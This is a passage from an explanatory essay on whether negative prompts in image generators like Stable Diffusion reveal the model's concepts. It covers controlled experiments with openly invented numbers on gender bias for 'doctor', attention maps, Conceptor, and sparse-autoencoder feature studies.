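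Some evidence suggests that captions don't explain everything. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared how often a concept and a label appeared together in training captions with how much the concept mattered inside vision transformers, a type of network that processes images. The correlation was only about 0.06 to 0.08. But these networks weren't image generators, and counting words in captions misses things in the pictures that the captions don't mention. For example, hats can appear in pictures captioned "moustache" even if no caption contains the word "hat".

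The text encoder is another possible source, since it may give "moustache" and "top hat" overlapping embeddings. Research on gender bias shows how hard it is to trace an association to one component. *FAIRT2V* (2026) found that a CLIP encoder grouped gender-neutral descriptions of occupations by gender, and identified text encoding as the main source of bias in video generators. *LightFair* (2025) found that the text encoder introduced bias and the denoiser amplified it. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) found that the denoiser's arrangement of concepts mirrored the encoder's bias, and that correcting only one of them made the pictures less coherent. The model's concept may therefore lie in either network, or in how they work together.

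Removing a concept can also damage related ones because they overlap inside the denoiser. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for erasing a concept from a generator, such as "horse", while keeping related ones, such as "donkey". It measured how much of a concept's region in Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations is shared with related concepts. The overlap was 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog". After a strong erasure method removed the target concept, the score for preserving related concepts was 32% for "castle" and 2% for "dog".

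The encoder could explain some of this overlap, but probably not all. In SDXL, the CLIP embeddings already overlapped for nine of ten concepts. In FLUX, the T5 embeddings didn't overlap measurably for any of the five concepts tested, yet erasing a concept still damaged its neighbours. These findings concern erasure, not negative prompts, but they show that removing one concept can damage another because their activations overlap. To show this, the researchers had to measure the activations as well as look at the pictures.

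The guidance scale can also decide whether the hat disappears. Suppose top hats have a strength of 0.5 in the pictures for "Victorian gentleman" and 0.6 in those for "moustache". With "moustache" as the negative prompt, the strength of the hat is

0.5w − 0.6(w − 1)

This is 0.5 at w = 1, 0.3 at w = 3 and −0.15 at w = 7.5. The model's predictions for the two prompts don't change with w, but a user who tried only w = 7.5 might conclude that hats belong to the model's concept of a moustache, while a user who tried only w = 3 might not.

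The seed and the timing of the negative prompt can decide it too, again with no change in the model.

### If a concept is a pattern of use

One reply to the equal-predictions argument is that it sets too high a standard for having a concept. On a functional view, a network has the concept of a moustache if it uses the concept correctly, which means drawing a moustache when asked, leaving it out when asked, and combining it with other things. On this view, two networks that do all this identically have the same concept, however they compute it. Kumar and colleagues consider the same reply about the skull, that if the picture looks right, it may not matter whether the network represents its symmetry.

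On this view, part of the original conclusion still holds. If removing moustaches reliably removes top hats, that shows something about how the model uses "moustache", even without examining the network's internals. This may be enough for someone who only wants to control the pictures.

But one removal is only a small part of the pattern of use that the functional view considers. That pattern also includes what the generator draws when a user asks for a clean-shaven gentleman in a top hat, or a bareheaded one with a moustache. If it draws both without difficulty, it uses the two concepts separately, and the subtraction explains the joint removal better than the concept does. The functional view therefore doesn't support concluding from one joint removal that "the model's moustache includes hats", even as a claim only about behaviour.

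It also leaves out what happens when the network changes. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) compared networks with the same outputs but different internals. In one experiment, the networks computed the absolute value of a number, whose graph is a symmetrical V. Some were built by hand to use one mechanism for both sides of the V, and others learned the function by ordinary training. Lehman and Stanley then trained each network on positive numbers only, switching many times between a V with a different slope and the original.

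The hand-built networks preserved the other side of the V much better. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over ordinarily trained networks that drew the same pictures. The advantage depended on making changes that fitted the network's organisation, and too large a change of slope could break the symmetry even in a hand-built network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a general gap between observation and intervention, in which two representations can be equivalent for every observation and still respond differently to an intervention.

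A defender of the functional view can count these differences as part of the pattern of use, so that having a concept also involves how the network would respond to further training. This is reasonable, but it gives up the advantage of judging by the pictures. A negative prompt doesn't change the weights, so the pictures it produces can't show how the network would respond to training that changes them.

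### When the moustache stays

A model can still have a concept of a moustache when a negative prompt fails to remove one. The king stayed male even though Stable Diffusion readily draws men and women on request, and another calculation with the same model's predictions did change his sex. In the experiment with coloured digits, the models trained on incomplete combinations failed about 95% of the requests that ruled out a colour, even though every colour appeared in training.

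A concept may be hard to remove because the model has learned it well. If moustaches are a strong part of the prediction for "Victorian gentleman", the prediction for "moustache" has to match that strength in the same part of the image and at the same step to cancel it. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) handles such cases by changing the prompt's embedding instead of relying on a subtraction at the end of each step.

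The moustache would also stay if the generator had never learned the word. Its prediction for the word would then be close to its prediction for the empty prompt, so using the word as a negative prompt would have about the same effect as ordinary guidance. The finished portrait looks much the same in both cases, but asking the generator for "a man with a moustache" should usually distinguish them.

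## Controls and internal measurements that test the inference

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image generator associates "doctor" with "man". They ask for "a photo of a doctor", enter "man" as the negative prompt and get far fewer men. As with the top hat, this could happen for several reasons. Control conditions can rule some of them out, as the experiment below shows with invented numbers.

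### The doctor experiment

The experimenter uses the same 200 seeds with each negative prompt, at w = 7.5. Someone who doesn't know which negative prompt produced a picture records whether the doctor looks male, female or unclear.

| Negative prompt (invented results) | Looks male | Looks female | Unclear, or no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| "Bicycle" | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| "Man" | 30% | 55% | 15% |

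Compared with the empty prompt, "man" lowers the share of men by 50 points. But "bicycle" lowers it by 8 points, although the word doesn't mention sex. The effect specific to "man" is therefore 72 − 30 = 42 points. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.089

or about 9 points either way, at the usual 95% level. Matching the seeds can narrow this. If 88 seeds give a man with "bicycle" but not with "man", and only 4 do the reverse, the margin falls to about 7 points.

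The 8-point fall with "bicycle" has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it may be chance. It could also be real, because ordinary guidance exaggerates whatever is typical of doctors, and replacing the empty prompt may remove some of that exaggeration. Or perhaps photographs of bicycles often show men riding them, which would make "bicycle" a poor choice of unrelated word. Trying "teapot" and "cloud" as well would show how much the result depends on the word chosen.

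Testing synonyms as negative prompts shows whether the effect depends on one word. If "male" leaves 41% men and "guy" leaves 37%, the effect probably comes from something these words share. If only "man" lowered the share of men, the cause could be a peculiarity of the training images captioned with that word. Testing "woman" would also help, since it should raise the share of men. If it lowered the share too, both words might be removing people from the images.

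The experimenter then repeats the main conditions at other guidance scales.

| Guidance scale (invented results) | Empty | "Bicycle" | "Man" | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 0 points |
| w = 3 | 74% | 69% | 46% | 23 points |
| w = 7.5 | 80% | 72% | 30% | 42 points |

At w = 1, the usual formula ignores the negative prompt, so each seed must give the same picture in every column. If the pictures differ, the program has a bug. The first row also shows that the model draws 64% men without guidance, so the 80% figure describes the model and the sampler together.

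Off-target changes need the same comparison with "bicycle". Suppose 85% of doctors wear white coats when the negative prompt is "bicycle" but only 70% do when it is "man". This fall alone doesn't show that the prediction for "man" includes white coats, because a change in who appears could also cause it. If 95% of the male doctors, 62% of the female doctors and half of the unclear cases wear white coats under both negative prompts, then the change in who appears accounts for the whole fall, and the negative prompt need not have acted on coats at all.

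### What the counts establish

None of these conditions tests whether "doctor" is tied to "man", because a negative prompt of "man" should reduce the number of men in almost any set of pictures of people. The experimenter has to change the positive prompt to find out whether the effect is different for doctors.

Suppose "a photo of a person" gives 50% men with "bicycle" as the negative prompt and 14% with "man", a specific effect of 36 points. The effect for doctors was 42 points, but the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 12, so there is no sign that "man" acts differently on doctors. The association between doctors and men appears in the "bicycle" results, where 72% of doctors but only 50% of people in general look male. That difference is 22 points, give or take 9, and can be measured without using "man" as a negative prompt.

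| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The fall is chance | No clear difference between "man" and "bicycle" | Ruled out |
| Any negative prompt does this | An equal fall with "bicycle" | Ruled out |
| "Man" pushes people out of the picture | More unclear cases, but no more women | Could explain up to 12 of the 42 points |
| The prediction for "man" contains a male appearance | A fall with synonyms too, and a larger one at higher scales | Survives |
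| The model draws more men for "doctor" than for "person" | A difference without "man" as the negative prompt | Survives |
| One internal variable makes both "man" and "doctor" look male | The same counts as separate variables could give | Not tested |

More seeds won't settle the last row, because networks with different internals can make the same predictions. It takes measurements inside the network.

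### Attention maps

The easiest internal measurement shows which parts of a picture attend to a word. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged Stable Diffusion 2's cross-attention weights to the size of the picture and added them up over all layers, attention heads and denoising steps. This produces a heat map, called a DAAM map, for each word of the prompt.

To test the maps, they outlined the objects in 100 generated pictures by hand. Each map's score was the area it shared with the outline divided by the total area the two covered. For common objects, the maps scored 0.65 at the best threshold. A mask covering the whole picture scored 0.20, and networks trained to outline objects scored up to 0.84. In a separate test, human raters judged the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" on average, and those for numerals and adverbs nearer to "fair".

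Tang and colleagues conclude that these tests prove their method correct. But both tests check only whether a map covers the place where a person would expect to see what the word describes. They don't show how the word affects that part of the image. For example, a map for "doctor" might cover the face whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

In one of their experiments, they generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" while keeping the attention maps from the first picture. The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey or wooden. Since the maps were the same each time, the difference must have come from the information that the attention carried, which a heat map doesn't display.

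A pattern inside the model can also be a result of a mistake rather than its cause. Prompts for two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", produced both 52% of the time, compared with 61% for dissimilar things. The attention maps for similar things overlapped about twice as much, and pictures with high overlap were usually wrong. Confused attention might spoil the picture, but the overlap could equally result from the mistake, because if the model has drawn only a giraffe, the word "zebra" has nothing else to match.

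Researchers have used DAAM to study gender bias, for example in *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023). But DAAM adds up all the attention heads, which may hide differences between them. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes scores for how strongly each head responds to a visual concept, which could help find the heads that influence the sex of a generated doctor.

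### A concept as a list of words

Another method, Conceptor, describes a concept in terms of other words (*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023). It starts from 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for a word such as "secretary", and trains a small network to give each of the text encoder's roughly 50,000 tokens a weight of zero or more. The weighted sum of the tokens' embeddings forms an artificial token, and training adjusts the weights until that token helps the denoiser reconstruct the pictures. Conceptor keeps the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

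For "secretary", the list included "clerk", "wife", "womens", "girl" and "ladies". For "opera singer", it included "soprano", "obese" and "overweight". When Chefer and colleagues changed the training pictures and the starting weights, 72% to 80% of the top ten tokens stayed the same. Pictures made from the artificial tokens also resembled the originals. Over 188 concepts, their distance from the originals on a standard measure was 9.8, compared with 18.2 for the best alternative and 7.1 between two sets of original pictures.

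The researchers tested individual tokens by changing their weights and regenerating the image from the same seed. For "professor", the token "nerdy" controlled the baldness, glasses, suit and background library. For "president", removing the token "Trump" changed the image from a president with some of Donald Trump's features to one who resembled Barack Obama.

These interventions show what a token does within Conceptor's list, but not that the model uses the same components when it processes the original word. Conceptor searches for another input that gives similar pictures, and two inputs can give similar pictures through different activations. If "man" appeared on the list for "doctor", it would show that adding some "man" helps to reproduce the model's pictures of doctors. That would be good evidence of a regularity in the outputs, but the word "doctor" might produce male faces in some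 other way.

The same problem affects the suggestion that Conceptor can find biases that aren't visible in the pictures, such as an association between journalists and Jews. Conceptor fits its weights to pictures, so a token with no visible effect needs some other confirmation. A token's effect also depends on context. By itself, the token "link" produces the video game character of that name, but in the list for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides. The weights also can't be negative, so a list can't express that a concept lacks something.

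### Features inside image generators

Sparse autoencoders allow direct study of a model's activations by breaking them down into features. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on activations from four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, using 1.5 million prompts and 5,120 features per block. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to part of a picture makes that texture appear there.

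One experiment used pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny", and ran both from the same noise. It then moved the features that were most active on the pig into the bunny run. In eight of nine kinds of edit, moving features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than moving individual neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of disturbance to the picture.

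The exception was deleting an object, which is what negative prompts are used for. When this failed, the object often moved elsewhere in the picture. So if suppressing a "male" feature leaves a doctor looking male, the feature may still be one the model uses.

Guidance complicates these tests. Adding the tiger feature to both the prompted run and the empty-prompt run had no visible effect, even at twice the usual strength. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the empty-prompt run. This fits the guidance formula, which doesn't magnify a change common to both runs.

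The best time to read a feature may be a bad time to change it. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Features from the first step predicted where objects would appear in the final image, with an overlap score of about 0.26. That score is modest, since masks covering the whole picture scored 0.20 on Tang and colleagues' pictures, but the current estimate of the image showed nothing recognisable at that step.

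By the middle of the run, the features predicted the layout much better, but changing them no longer moved the objects. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to another corner, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into a second book. Changing a "cartoon" feature early in the run altered the layout without making the picture a cartoon, while changing it in the middle produced a cartoon style. An experimenter who suppressed a "male" feature only at the wrong stage could therefore conclude that the feature does nothing.

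The early interventions had to be very strong. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypassed the interventions through the run with the empty prompt and through U-Net connections that skip the altered layers.

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Shi, Li and colleagues look for the features behind a generator's gender imbalance. They train a classifier to estimate sex from the activations, calculate how much each feature contributes to the estimate, and then weaken or strengthen the features that contribute most. They report that different features control different characteristics, such as hairstyle, so a "male" appearance may depend on several variables. But a classifier may also rely on short hair because it usually goes with men, so a feature that changes the classifier's output isn't necessarily a feature for sex.

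The study closest to the doctor experiment is *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which works on the text encoder. The researchers took short biographies of people in 28 professions and, for each profession, subtracted the average features of the women's biographies from those of the men's. While generating a picture, they shifted the encoding of the job title away from the male side. They made ten pictures for each of 83 professions and measured what share showed the more common sex.

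In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, a change of about 14 pictures in 830. If a coin toss decided the sex in each picture, the share would still be about 62%, because ten tosses usually split unevenly. Most of the imbalance therefore remained. In SDXL, the share fell by more than 6 percentage points, but a standard measure of image quality also fell, from 13.8 to 10.3.

Wu and colleagues also ran a control similar to "bicycle" in the doctor experiment. They replaced the difference between men and women with the average of the two, which shouldn't point towards either sex. With the average, the more common sex made up 81.5% of pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 81.9% with the gender difference. In version 2.1 the figures were 82.8% and 82.5%. The gender difference did clearly better only in version 1.4, by 1.4 points. So at least some of the improvement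 may come from disturbing the encoding of the job title in any direction. With only ten pictures per profession, gaps this small may also be due to chance.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to find features that show when something enters a picture. Activations change slowly from one denoising step to the next, so an ordinary autoencoder uses much of its capacity to represent what was already there. The method predicts each activation from an earlier one, removes the predictable part, and trains the autoencoder on what remains.

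One test of the method switched the prompt partway through generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example from a cat to a tiger. Using only the five features that changed most, the method identified which of four points the switch happened at in 60% of 1,160 runs. The same autoencoder without the prediction step got 25%, which is no better than guessing. When the new prompt was in place from the start, the method correctly identified the earliest stage in 260 of 290 runs.

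A similar analysis could show when a negative prompt starts to affect the sex of a doctor, but not what the features mean. Yeung and colleagues found that the five features didn't identify the kind of edit, and they leave open what causal role the features play.

### A direct test

No published study appears to compare what a negative prompt changes in a picture with the features inside the network. Ban and colleagues come closest, but they measured attention and noise predictions rather than features. Yeung and colleagues used an empty negative prompt throughout and recorded activations only from the run with the positive prompt.

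The doctor experiment could be extended to test whether a negative prompt works through particular features inside the model. The experimenter would first use pictures made without a negative prompt to look for features that are more active on male faces than on female ones across many professions. They would then generate "a photo of a doctor" with the negative prompt "man", suppressing those features only in the run for "man". If the negative prompt works through these features, suppressing them should remove most of its effect and raise the share of men from 30% towards the 72% seen with "bicycle". Suppressing equally active features unrelated to sex should leave the share near 30%.

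The experimenter would then suppress the same "male" features in the run for "doctor" instead, with an empty negative prompt. If this also reduces the number of men, the two prompts probably share part of the mechanism that produces male faces. If it doesn't, even though suppressing the features in the run for "man" brought the men back, "doctor" may produce male faces by another route. A null result would need careful interpretation because of the timing and the possible detours that Tinaz and colleagues describe. But this test could distinguish between hypotheses that imply the same counts in the original experiment.

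Research on erasing concepts from generators gives another reason to measure a model's internal activity, because a concept can disappear from the outputs while traces of it remain in the network. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes switching off the features specific to a concept. Switching off features at one layer doesn't undo what earlier layers computed, so information about the concept may remain even if no picture shows it. A negative prompt leaves even more in place, since it changes none of the weights.

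### Features or neurons

Researchers also disagree about which internal unit to measure. Shi and colleagues give the standard argument for sparse autoencoders, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have to separate those concepts to understand the network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued against this view in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

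Both findings concern language models, whereas the comparison by Surkov and colleagues favoured features over neurons in an image generator. But they chose which neurons to move by averaging each neuron's activation over positions and steps, which can cancel positive values against negative ones. The test may therefore have missed neurons that serve one function when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. Repeating the comparison with positive and negative activations separated would be a fairer test of Cammarata's view.

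The choice of unit affects whether "man" and "doctor" appear to share a variable. A male appearance might correspond to one direction in the activations, to several autoencoder features for hair, jaw and clothing, or to dozens of neurons. The number of features also depends on how many the researcher gives the autoencoder. Two studies of the same generator could therefore reach different answers even if all their measurements were correct.
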